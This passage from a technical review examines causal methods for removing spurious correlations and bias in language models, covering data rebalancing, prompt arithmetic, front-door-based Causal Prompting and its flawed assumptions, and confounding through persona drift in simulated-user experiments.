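
The simplest remedy removes the correlation from the training data by giving each example the weight

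P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

If East and West contribute the same number of notes and have diagnosis rates of 50% and 20%, positive notes get a weight of 0.7 at East and 1.75 at West. Negative notes get 1.3 and 0.81. After weighting, 35% of the notes at each hospital are positive. Upsampling achieves a similar balance by repeating examples from the rarer combinations of label and source. Downsampling, which Landeiro and Culotta compared with adjustment, instead removes examples from the more common combinations.

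Of the other methods in the table, LISA blends pairs of examples that share a label or a source. DFR fine-tunes as usual, then retrains the final layer on a balanced subset. IRM looks for features for which the same final layer is best at every source. MMD trains the model to represent texts from different sources similarly. CDANN trains a second network to guess the source from the features and the label, while training the main network to make it fail. The table reports accuracy in the worst group after the reversal.

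| Method | Drug abuse, by institution | Hospital death, by admission route | Hate speech, by dataset | Hospital death, by sex | Sentence inference, by genre | Toxic comments, by mention of Black identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
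| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| MMD | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| CDANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Downsampling was best or tied for best on five of the six tasks, even though it trains on less data. LISA came close, and Tan and colleagues cite evidence that its gains may come from implicitly balancing the data. Among the methods without any balancing, IRM had the highest averages, 0.59 on the first three tasks and 0.42 on the others, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning.

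These results are weaker evidence against invariance penalties than they appear. The MMD method in the comparison pulls together all texts from the two sources without holding the label fixed, so it enforces f(X) ⊥ Z rather than the condition that Tan and colleagues derived. They did not test the conditional penalty that worked for Veitch and colleagues. CDANN accounts for the label, but on average it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

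The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning could recognise the right content, but it had apparently also learned to rate one source above the other. On the last three tasks, downsampling raised the average AUPRC from 0.51 to 0.71 when Tan and colleagues ranked all test texts together. When they ranked each source's texts separately and averaged the two scores, both methods reached 0.69, which suggests that the two models were about equally good at ordering texts from a single source. Stopping the training earlier did not help, because performance after the reversal never approached performance without a shift at any point in training.

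Balancing does not always work either. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that it can produce a robust and optimal model when the label causes the text and the correlation is purely spurious. When the text causes the label, balancing can give robustness but may reduce accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT to predict helpfulness votes on Amazon reviews with planted word markers. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.09 to 0.40 on data without the correlation. The balanced model's accuracy on its own training distribution was 0.57, against 0.66 for a model trained with only the labels balanced. Part of that gap came from the planted correlation, because without it the second model dropped to 0.56 and the balanced one scored 0.58.

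Balancing also fails when a feature depends on both the label and the source together. If doctors at East write a certain phrase only for patients with heart failure, and doctors at West never write it, the phrase still predicts the diagnosis after balancing. In an image task with this kind of feature, Schrouff and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of zero. A second confounder that the developer has not balanced is also a problem. Adding an invariance penalty to balanced data can make a model less robust. With hundreds of sources, some combinations of label and source will be so rare that downsampling leaves little to train on.

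### Prompt arithmetic

A developer can edit a model after training instead of changing its training data. Ilharco and colleagues introduced one way to do this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights to get a task vector, which lists the changes that fine-tuning made. A user can then add or subtract this vector to edit or remove a behaviour without further training, as *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) explains. Ding's team applied the idea to clinical data in *Tailoring Task Arithmetic to Address Bias in Models Trained on Multi-institutional Datasets* (2025).

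Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, applied the same arithmetic to soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors, 100 in their main experiments, that takes the place of written instructions in front of the text. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Plain prompt arithmetic has three steps:

1. Start from a prompt P₀ and train it to predict the label. The result is Pₜ, and the task vector is τₜ = Pₜ − P₀.
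2. Start from P₀ again and train on the same texts to predict the source. The change in the prompt is the confounder vector τ_c.
3. Combine them as P = P₀ + τₜ + λτ_c.

The number λ sets how much of the confounder vector is added to the final prompt, and a negative λ subtracts it. Sheng and colleagues choose λ by performance on the worst-performing group of a validation set with the same correlation as the training data.

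The arithmetic assumes that the two vectors' effects add up. In a neural network they generally do not, so a vector learned around P₀ may have a different effect once the prompt has moved to Pₜ. The hybrid variant, HyPA, therefore learns the confounder vector around Pₜ, using a linear approximation of the model:

f_lin(x; Pₜ + τ) = f(x; Pₜ) + ∇f(x; Pₜ) · τ

The gradient ∇f measures how the output changes when each number in the prompt changes slightly. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez et al., 2023) proposed linearised training because it keeps tasks better separated, but it often lowers accuracy. HyPA uses linearised training only for the confounder and trains the task prompt with the full model.

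Sheng and colleagues tested the variants on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The table shows AUPRC after the correlation reversed. In the training sets, the positive rate in one group was either a fifth of the other's (0.2) or five times as high (5).

| Task | Plain, 0.2 | Fully linear, 0.2 | HyPA, 0.2 | Plain, 5 | Fully linear, 5 | HyPA, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
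| Hospital outcome, by sex | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Hate speech | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Toxic comments | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

HyPA scored higher than plain prompt arithmetic in all ten settings, by more than 0.2 on hate speech and toxic comments when the ratio was 0.2. It also had smaller differences between the two groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate, both of which must be equal across groups if f(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds. But half of all test texts were positive, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. Compared with that baseline, HyPA was not useful on hospital outcomes in either direction and was of little use on hate speech when the ratio was 5.

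On the other tasks, learning the confounder vector around Pₜ generally worked better than learning it around P₀, but for hospital outcomes P₀ gave the better balance of performance and robustness. Sheng and colleagues tentatively suggest that when the task and the confounder share features, a vector learned around Pₜ also picks up task information, so removing the confounder hurts performance on the task. Their measurements of GPT-2's activations fit this account. For drug abuse and hate speech, a simple classifier could still identify the source from the activations after strong editing, although the source had less influence on the answer. For hospital outcomes, the information about patients' sex in the activations itself became weaker.

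On Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from Alibaba, HyPA's advantage over plain arithmetic disappeared at the largest size tested. Averaged over drug abuse and hate speech, HyPA raised AUPRC from 0.818 to 0.843 with 0.6 billion parameters and from 0.807 to 0.845 with 1.7 billion. With 8 billion, plain arithmetic scored 0.913 and HyPA 0.912. These figures compare only the two variants, so they do not show how much the largest model gained from removing the confounder.

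HyPA did better than IRM, DFR and several other established methods on nearly all tasks, and about as well as task arithmetic applied to all of GPT-2's weights. Sheng and colleagues did not compare it with upsampling or downsampling, the strongest methods in the DeconDTN-Toolkit experiments, so there is no evidence yet that prompt arithmetic works better than balancing the data.

### What each method requires

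All these methods need the source of each training text, but not of new texts. They differ in how much control over the model they require.

| Method | Training | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor adjustment | A separate logistic regression | Embeddings only, or none if the features are words |
| Rebalancing | Ordinary fine-tuning on a resampled dataset | Whatever ordinary fine-tuning needs |
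| Invariance penalty | Fine-tuning with an added term in the objective | Weights and training code |
| Task arithmetic | Two rounds of fine-tuning, for label and source | All weights, before and after |
| Prompt arithmetic | Two soft prompts, for label and source | Gradients, and the ability to insert vectors before the text |

Rebalancing is the only one of the four fine-tuning and prompting methods that works with a company's closed model, and it requires the company to offer fine-tuning on uploaded examples. Prompt arithmetic leaves the weights unchanged, but it uses soft prompts, which developers can't train or insert through a service that accepts only written text.

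## Debiasing by prompt when the confounder is not observed

All the methods so far need a record of the source of each training text, which someone prompting a finished model doesn't have. The unwanted correlation usually comes from pretraining, the model's first training on a huge collection of text, and nobody recorded the common cause behind it. For example, laptop buyers who complain about the battery often complain about the screen too, because an unhappy buyer finds fault with everything. A model trained on their reviews may then judge a buyer's opinion of the screen partly by the remarks about the battery. The confounder here is the buyer's mood, and we can't use the backdoor formula because it averages over recorded values of the confounder.

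### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment uses an observed mediator instead. Let X be the cause, Y the outcome, U the unrecorded confounder and M the mediator. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, state three conditions:

- M lies on every causal path from X to Y.
- There is no open backdoor path from X to M.
- X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

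Together they mean that X affects Y only through M, and that U affects M only through X. The derivation then has two steps:

1. Find the effect of X on M. With no open backdoor path between them, the observed probability is already the effect: P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).
2. Find the effect of M on Y. The path M ← X ← U → Y connects them, but X lies on it and is on record, so backdoor adjustment for X works: P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

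Combining the two gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The second sum runs over every value x′ that the cause can take, not only the value x whose effect the analyst wants to know.

Suppose a drug helps patients recover only by lowering their blood pressure. Doctors give it mostly to frail patients, who recover less often, and nobody records frailty. In this invented example, half of all patients take the drug, and blood pressure falls in 75% of those who take it and 25% of those who do not. The table shows the share of patients who recover.

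| | Blood pressure fell | Blood pressure did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 66% | 26% |
| No drug | 84% | 44% |

Overall, 56% of patients on the drug recover, compared with 54% of the others, so the drug looks almost useless. Half the patients are in each row, so step 2 takes the plain average of the rows, which gives a recovery rate of 75% if blood pressure falls and 35% if it does not. If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 35% = 65%. If nobody took it, the rate would be 45%. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, and the analyst can calculate this without knowing who was frail. The calculation needs some patients in all four cells of the table.

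### Causal Prompting

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, applied this formula to language models. X is the prompt, A is the answer and U is whatever bias the model absorbed in training. The mediator R is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The method extends self-consistency, a form of voting in which the user samples many chains of thought for one question and takes the most common answer. Causal Prompting works as follows:

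1. Put a few solved examples before the question and sample 40 chains of thought.
2. Use a small language model, the encoder, to convert each chain into an embedding. Group the embeddings into eight clusters and keep the chain nearest the centre of each.
3. Weight each of these eight chains by its cluster's share of the 40. This share estimates P(r | do(X)).
4. For each of the eight, search the training set for examples with similar faulty reasoning. Put the closest one to three before the question, each with its faulty chain and a corrected one.
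5. Ask the model ten times to improve the chain and answer the question. The share of the ten that give answer A estimates P(A | do(r)).
6. Multiply each share by the chain's weight, add up the results for each answer and choose the answer with the highest total.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, a version of BERT, separately for each language model and task. They trained it to place a chain close to the language model's paraphrase of that chain and far from other chains.

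Step 4 replaces the sum over x′, an average over all possible prompts that cannot be computed. The approximation, which Zhang and colleagues borrowed from image captioning, evaluates a model once at an average input instead of averaging its outputs over many inputs. A prompt also cannot fit the whole training set, so they chose the examples most likely to help with the current chain. They did not edit the question because that would change its meaning.

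In one example, a merchant can buy jewellery for $5,000 that will rise in value by 2.5%, or gadgets for $8,000 that will rise by 1.2%. The jewellery yields the larger profit, $125 compared with $96. Of 40 chains of thought from Llama 3, 19 answered $96 and 18 answered $125, so voting selected the wrong answer. Causal Prompting gave $125 a score of 0.755 and $96 a score of 0.1725.

The reversal happened in the clustering. The two clusters represented by a chain that answered $96 contained only seven of the 40 chains, so at least 12 of the chains that answered $96 were in clusters represented by a chain that answered $125. Weighting the eight representatives' own answers by cluster size would already have given $125 a lead of 0.825 to 0.175. Steps 4 and 5, which are meant to remove the confounding, slightly reduced this lead.

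Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. The table compares it with voting over 40 chains. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require combining facts from several passages. Their scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and the other scores are accuracy.

| Task | Llama 2-7B, voting | Llama 2-7B, Causal Prompting | Llama 3-8B, voting | Llama 3-8B, Causal Prompting | GPT-3.5, voting | GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting |
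|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 31.9 | 36.5 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | 6.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 70.2 |
| HotpotQA | 49.3 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 41.6 | 58.2 |
| MuSiQue | 31.2 | 34.7 | 41.4 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| Sentiment about one feature of a product | 53.7 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Sentence inference | 33.6 | 50.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 71.9 |
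| Fact checking | 72.2 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 86.5 |

The gains are consistent, but the comparison favours the new method. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an answer only if the winning answer's share of the first vote fell below a threshold, and they reported each score at the threshold that worked best for that model and dataset. The best thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 1. When they adjusted every answer, Llama 3's performance on the last three tasks dropped significantly. They explain that in classification the faulty and corrected chains usually end in opposite labels, so the examples can lead the model to reverse a correct answer.

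The last three tasks also have altered test sets, which give the most direct evidence about bias. In the sentiment data, for instance, some altered reviews praise the feature in question and criticise the others. A method that removes a bias should narrow the accuracy gap between ordinary and altered texts. With Llama 3, the accuracy of voting fell from 80.6% on ordinary reviews to 73.5% on altered ones, while that of Causal Prompting fell only from 79.8% to 78.7%. The gap narrowed by only about one point on sentence inference (from 19 to 18) and fact checking (from 14 to 13). With Llama 2, the gap narrowed greatly on sentiment but widened on the other two tasks, because accuracy rose more on the ordinary texts. The evidence that the method reduces bias, rather than errors in general, therefore comes mainly from the sentiment task.

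### Adding documents and shortening the reasoning

Many questions come with documents that the model should use. Zhao and colleagues argue that these documents influence both the question and the reasoning, so they open a backdoor path from X to M and break the second condition. Conditional front-door adjustment allows for such a path if the analyst has recorded a variable that blocks it. The formula applies front-door adjustment within each value e of that variable and then averages over the values:

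P(a | do(q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_c P(c | q, e) Σ_q′ P(a | c, q′, e) P(q′ | e)

Here q is the question, c the chain of thought and e the documents. Zhao and colleagues then drop the sum over q′, on the grounds that the question stays the same.

To vary the documents, they ask the model for the five entities most relevant to the question and a substitute for each, then make five altered versions of the documents, each with four of the five entities replaced. The model also writes 30 chains from the original documents, which they reduce to five by clustering. They score each of these five chains by how often the model reasons similarly with the altered documents and how often the answer changes in those cases.

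The second part of this score measures whether the answer depends on the documents, whereas the probability in the formula would be the share of chains that give answer a. Testing for dependence is sensible, because an answer that stays the same when four key entities are replaced may come from the model's memory, but the test does not follow from the front-door derivation.

Averaged over four datasets, the method of Zhao and colleagues raised exact matches from 20.6% with voting to 23.3% on Llama 2, from 36.3% to 40.6% on Llama 3 and from 45.3% to 48.4% on GPT-3.5. When they inserted irrelevant text into the documents of a science quiz, Llama 3's score fell by 0.8 points with their method and by 4.1 with voting. The results depended most on the choice of entities. Replacing the least relevant entities lowered the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from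 53.4 to 49.8, just below the 50.2 for voting.

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two formulas. A small classifier sorts questions by type. The method applies the standard formula to maths problems and the conditional formula to questions that draw on several passages. For commonsense questions and fact checking, the choice depends on whether the user has supplied documents. But the method keeps the documents fixed, so the conditional formula only multiplies every answer's score by the same number, and the choice of formula cannot change which answer scores highest.

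They also replaced full chains of thought with sketches, which consist of equations or of keywords joined by arrows, so the method needs much less computation. Causal Prompting generates 40 chains and then 80 revised ones for every question it adjusts, three times as many as voting over 40. Li and colleagues generate nine sketches and 12 answers. Their sketches typically took fewer than three steps, compared with more than six for ordinary chains of thought on datasets such as HotpotQA, and their method used fewer tokens than the other causal methods they tested. Sketches were less accurate than full chains, however. With GPT-3.5, they scored 48.3% on MATH and 79.5% on fact checking, compared with 53.0% and 83.2% for full chains.

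Accuracy is hard to compare across the three studies because their baseline results differ. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues reported that Causal Prompting raised exact matches by 16.6 points over voting. For the same method, dataset and model, Zhao and colleagues measured a gain of 0.1 points, and Li and colleagues measured 2.3. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, Li and colleagues reported 62% for voting, while Zhang and colleagues reported 80%. With Llama 3.1, Li and colleagues reported 31% for voting, less than the 38% for a single chain. The slightly older Llama 3 reached 82% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues' method scored 80% with Llama 3.1, so most of its apparent advantage over voting comes from a weak baseline.

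Some of Li and colleagues' figures also cannot be right. For MuSiQue with GPT-3.5, they report 77.0% exact matches and an F1 of 67.2, but average F1 cannot be lower than the exact-match rate, because every exact match has a perfect F1 score.

All three teams used models from 2024 or earlier, the largest being GPT-3.5, and none tested a model trained to reason at length before answering.

### Where the confounding lies

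Front-door adjustment requires the written reasoning to carry the whole effect of the question on the answer. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that a model's answer does not always follow from its chain of thought, and they offer this as a reason to include U in the graph. But if a model can reach its answer without using the written reasoning, the question affects the answer by a second route and the first condition fails. Li and colleagues cite a finding that subtle cues in a prompt can produce plausible but wrong reasoning and lower accuracy by up to 36%. They interpret this as the model justifying an answer it already favoured. In that case the bias also shapes the reasoning, which breaks the second condition. (The next section covers how researchers measure whether written reasoning is faithful.)

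Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that U may influence the reasoning, but they leave this arrow out of the graph for simplicity and because they observed that models often reason correctly until the last step. In the merchant example, however, one of the wrong chains makes its mistake in the reasoning. It correctly calculates the figures needed for both profits, then decides that the merchant should buy whatever will be worth most in total. All ten attempts to improve this chain still ended in $96. The formula takes the distribution of chains as given, so a bias in the chains remains in the result.

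The assumption about the prompt is harder to defend. The graph has an arrow from U to X, which means that the model's bias influences the prompt. In practice, a person or a program writes the prompt, and the model's weights have no influence on it. Setting the prompt is therefore an intervention, so there is no backdoor path to block, and P(A | do(x)) equals P(A | x), which anyone can estimate by sampling answers from the model.

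The confounding happened earlier, when people wrote the training data. An unhappy buyer wrote the remarks about both the battery and the screen, and the model learned the correlation between them. One could ask how the remarks would be related in that data if someone had set those about the battery independently of the buyer's mood. Front-door adjustment could in principle answer this if the model's probabilities match those of the training data and written reasoning in the data meets the three conditions. The user would have to place one chain of thought after many different questions and average the answers, weighted by how common each question is. But a calculation about jewellery makes no sense after a question about train times, so the required combinations hardly exist, as if most cells of the drug table were empty.

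None of the three methods attempts this. Causal Prompting varies the solved examples but never the question, and it picks the examples to suit the chain, whereas the weights P(x′) in the formula do not depend on the chain. The other two methods drop the sum over questions, which leaves

Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | m, x) = P(y | x)

This is the ordinary observed probability. In the drug example, it is 0.75 × 66% + 0.25 × 26% = 56%, the misleading figure that front-door adjustment was supposed to correct. The conditional version reduces in the same way to Σ_e P(a | q, e) P(e), which is backdoor adjustment for the documents but does not adjust for U.

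Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) noticed part of the problem in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*. They write that the standard front-door criterion does not apply to a language model with a fixed query, and propose a variant of the formula to get around this. But if the user has fixed the query, its effect on the answer is not confounded in the first place.

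### Voting, revision or adjustment

If the formula does not adjust for the confounder, something else must explain the gains, and extra sampling alone does not. When Zhang and colleagues let ordinary voting use up to 100 chains, its accuracy levelled off while that of Causal Prompting kept rising. Causal Prompting also did better with the same amount of compute.

However, Causal Prompting also gives the model a second attempt, along with examples of similar mistakes and their corrections. Ordinary voting has neither. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Llama 3, with these results:

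| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over 40 chains | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| Causal Prompting | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| With randomly chosen examples | 86.1 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 47.4 |
| With eight random chains instead of clusters | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
| Without weights | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |

Removing the weights hurts performance most, making it slightly or much worse than voting on three of the four datasets. Without weights, a cluster that contains one chain counts as much as one that contains 15, so the method loses information that ordinary voting uses about how often the model reasons in a certain way. That loss could explain the drop, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for the causal estimate.

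The variant with random chains comes closest to isolating the effect of revision. It picks eight of the model's chains at random, has the model revise each one ten times and takes an equally weighted vote over all 80 answers. Voting after revision accounts for most of the gain on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, about a third on GSM8K and almost none on MATH, and clustering accounts for the rest. Neither revision nor clustering needs a causal explanation, since a model may well do better after seeing similar mistakes corrected, and clustering can reduce the influence of stray chains.

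Random examples arguably fit the formula better than similar ones, because their selection does not depend on the chain. But they made the results worse on all four datasets, by almost ten points on MATH. This suggests that the examples help because they are relevant, not because they approximate an average over prompts. None of the three studies compares the causal formula with a non-causal method that uses the same examples, second attempt and clustering.

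### Prompts against social bias

Causality-guided prompting uses a causal graph to decide what to write in the prompt, without calculating an effect. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Prompting Fairness* to make a model's decisions, for example in hiring or health care, depend less on social information about the people concerned. An earlier version, *Steering LLMs Towards Unbiased Responses*, bases the prompts on causal accounts of how the training text came about and how the model reasons when it answers. Both accounts involve selection, a filter that determines which cases appear.

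Selection can create a correlation between two things that are unrelated in the world. Suppose a town has 100 female and 100 male nurses, and the same numbers of female and male surgeons. The local newspaper writes about every female nurse and every male surgeon, but only a fifth of the male nurses and female surgeons. Women are half of the town's nurses but five-sixths of the nurses in the newspaper, and a model trained on the newspaper will associate nursing with women.

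A prompt can act as a second filter because it changes which continuations the model is likely to produce. According to the survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), the framework's prompts discourage biased reasoning and encourage unbiased answers. For example, given a sentence about a nurse and a surgeon, a user might tell the model not to infer anyone's job from their sex, and might also tell it to use what the sentence says each person did.

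Li, Tang and colleagues report that the framework reduced bias on real-world datasets from several domains, even when they could only prompt the model and read its answers. Because the method does not estimate P(A | do(X)), it does not need the front-door conditions to hold. A developer can judge it by comparing the model's decisions with and without the added instructions. An improvement would not confirm the causal account of the training data, because an instruction to disregard sex could work wherever the bias came from.

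## Confounding in experiments and evaluations run on language models

A prompt's effect on the model's answer is not confounded, because the user sets the prompt. But researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people, to estimate how a change would affect those people. They describe a person in the prompt, show the model two versions of a message or product and compare the answers. Unlike a human subject, the model can respond to each version with no memory of the other. But the prompt describes only a small part of a person, and the model may fill in the rest differently for each version, so the two answers may not represent the same person.

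### Simulated users who change with the treatment

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, calls this problem user drift. In one example, a developer compares two health-coaching assistants by having a model play a 30-year-old man who talks to each. One discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the technical assistant and a less active man with the general one. If the simulated user then prefers the general assistant, the developer can't tell whether that assistant is better or less active men are easier to please.

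Let L be the attributes in the prompt (here age and sex), X all the user's attributes, A the assistant and Y the user's satisfaction. In a randomised trial, the average outcome with assistant a among people who fit the description is

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | L) dX

The integral averages over all the kinds of people who fit the description. A language model learns mostly from observational data, in which a technical conversation is evidence that the person is an athlete. Its simulated users therefore give

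E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX

The formulas differ only in their weights, as the backdoor formula and ordinary prediction do. The weights describe the mix of people, which is the same for both assistants in the trial but can depend on the assistant in the simulation.

Suppose half of all 30-year-old men are athletes, and the shares who would be satisfied are as follows (the numbers are invented):

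| | Technical assistant | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 60% | 50% |
| Less active men | 90% | 80% |

A randomised trial would find 75% satisfied with the technical assistant and 65% with the general one, an effect of +10 points. If the model plays an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical assistant but 20% of those with the general one, the simulation gives 66% and 74%, an effect of −8 points, and the developer would choose the wrong assistant.

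Lin and colleagues show that the true effect equals the observed effect minus a bias term, provided each condition is equally likely. The bias is how much the result would change if the users changed but the assistant stayed the same, averaged over the two assistants. In the example, the bias is −18 points for either assistant, so the true effect is −8 − (−18) = 10 points. With other numbers, drift could exaggerate a real effect instead of reversing it.

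In the training data, being an athlete is a confounder because it influences both the kind of conversation a man has and how he reacts to it. In the simulation, the model determines whether the man is an athlete after the assistant has spoken, so the assistant's vocabulary can influence this attribute, making it a mediator. It is not a mediator for real people, because an assistant's vocabulary cannot change how much they exercised in the past.

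### Detecting drift and correcting for it

Drift affects attributes that the prompt leaves out, so researchers cannot observe all of it. Lin and colleagues look for signs of it with negative control outcomes, quantities that the intervention cannot affect. For example, a coaching assistant cannot change a user's race or citizenship, so if simulated users report a different mix of races after talking to two different assistants, the two groups are not the same people. A good negative control must also depend on the attributes that might drift, or it will stay the same when they change.

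They measure the change by the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

The sum runs over the possible answers z. Suppose 50% of simulated users call themselves Democrats, 30% Republicans and 20% independents in one condition, compared with 30%, 50% and 20% in the other. The TVD is then ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Random variation keeps the measured distance above zero. For a yes-or-no trait with even odds, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition and about 0.25 with five.

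To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues add attributes to the persona, the description of the user in the prompt:

1. Run each persona many times under both conditions. After the intervention, ask the outcome question and the negative control questions in separate branches of the conversation, so that no answer influences another.
2. Compute the TVD for each persona and average the results. Stop if the average is below a chosen threshold.
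3. Otherwise, ask the simulated users in both conditions about further attributes, such as income or religion.
4. For each persona, pick one set of these answers at random from all the runs and add it to the description for both conditions.
5. Start again with the longer description and without the earlier conversations.

They add only a few attributes at a time because long descriptions require more computation and can make models less reliable, and every added detail may narrow the range of people the simulation covers.

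They tested this procedure in three settings, starting with only the user's age and sex. In a survey, the model received a statement for or against making border security a priority, then rated reducing illegal immigration as a high or low priority. In the other two settings, it discussed a book or a film with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about it, then rated how likely it was to read or watch it. Six models simulated the users: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. Most models played 100 personas with 30 runs each, but Gemini played only ten with five runs each, so its results are much noisier.

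Before any adjustment, the negative controls differed substantially between conditions for most models. With films, the differences were very small for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models infer less about a user from the conversation and so drift less. The survey results fit this explanation poorly, because Gemma-3-4B drifted most in the survey.

Adding attributes reduced drift in the survey, although drift rose at first for several models. With books, drift clearly fell for Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. With films, it fell for Gemma-4-31B and both versions of Qwen3. GPT-OSS-20B showed little change in either setting. The estimated effect of the intervention shifted over the first few rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had biased the initial estimates. Lin and colleagues did not run the same experiments on people, so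 the size of the bias before and after adjustment is unknown.

In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased drift in models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3, even though researchers commonly use these attributes to define simulated populations. Adding religion and attendance at services then reduced drift, as did adding questions written for the particular experiment. Lin and colleagues compare the initial rise to a known problem in ordinary statistics, where adjusting for some confounders but not others can increase bias. They recommend following general demographics with attributes related to the intervention and the outcome.

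But the intervention may also change an attribute that is closely related to it. The added survey questions included whether US borders are secure and how immigration affects the local economy. A real person might change their mind about either after reading a statement about immigration. These opinions would then be mediators, and fixing them in the persona would remove part of the effect. The estimate could still level off, but at the wrong value. One of the negative controls, a question about how much priority the government should give to terrorism, has a similar weakness because one of the two statements mentioned national security.

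The procedure also needs a model that keeps its assigned persona. After the conversations about books, Gemma-4-31B recalled its assigned attributes best, and adjustment with books and films had the clearest effect on its drift. Even when the two conditions become similar, the simulated population as a whole may move away from the one the researcher started with.

### Comparisons with human answers

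Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same kind of confounding earlier and had human data to compare with. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the regular price. When they raised a product's price, the model also gave higher figures for the price the shopper had last paid and for the price of a competing product. About 1,000 Americans answered the same purchase questions. Fewer of them bought as the price rose, whereas the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less.

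Describing the shoppers' demographics made the simulated answers more realistic but did not fully solve the problem. When the prompt stated the competitor's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise, whereas many real shoppers would not have checked the competitor's price. As Gui and Toubia expanded the description in stages from 14 attributes to 30, adding measures such as financial literacy and personality, the prediction error fell and then rose. They suggest that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions, so a detail that prevents drift can still make the simulated behaviour less realistic.

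A 2025 revision of the study proposes telling the model about the experiment instead. The new prompt states that the survey draws the price at random from a given range and that the customer does not know this. It reduced the average error in the predicted share of buyers by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both figures are poor, since always guessing 50% can never give an error above 0.5. Fine-tuning the model on human answers about other kinds of products helped much more, reducing the error to 0.134 with the original prompt and 0.113 with the new one.

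The new prompt also had the model predict a customer's behaviour as an expert instead of playing the customer, and the stated price range indicated what a normal price would be. The improvement therefore cannot be attributed to the mention of randomisation alone.

Holding an attribute constant is especially difficult when the simulated user has no preference. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. They tested five models on 477 scenarios and counted any shift with a total variation distance above 0.15. The choice shifted in at most 3.6% of scenarios when the persona stated a preference for vivid or muted colours, but in 38% to 76%, depending on the model, when it stated that the user had no preference.

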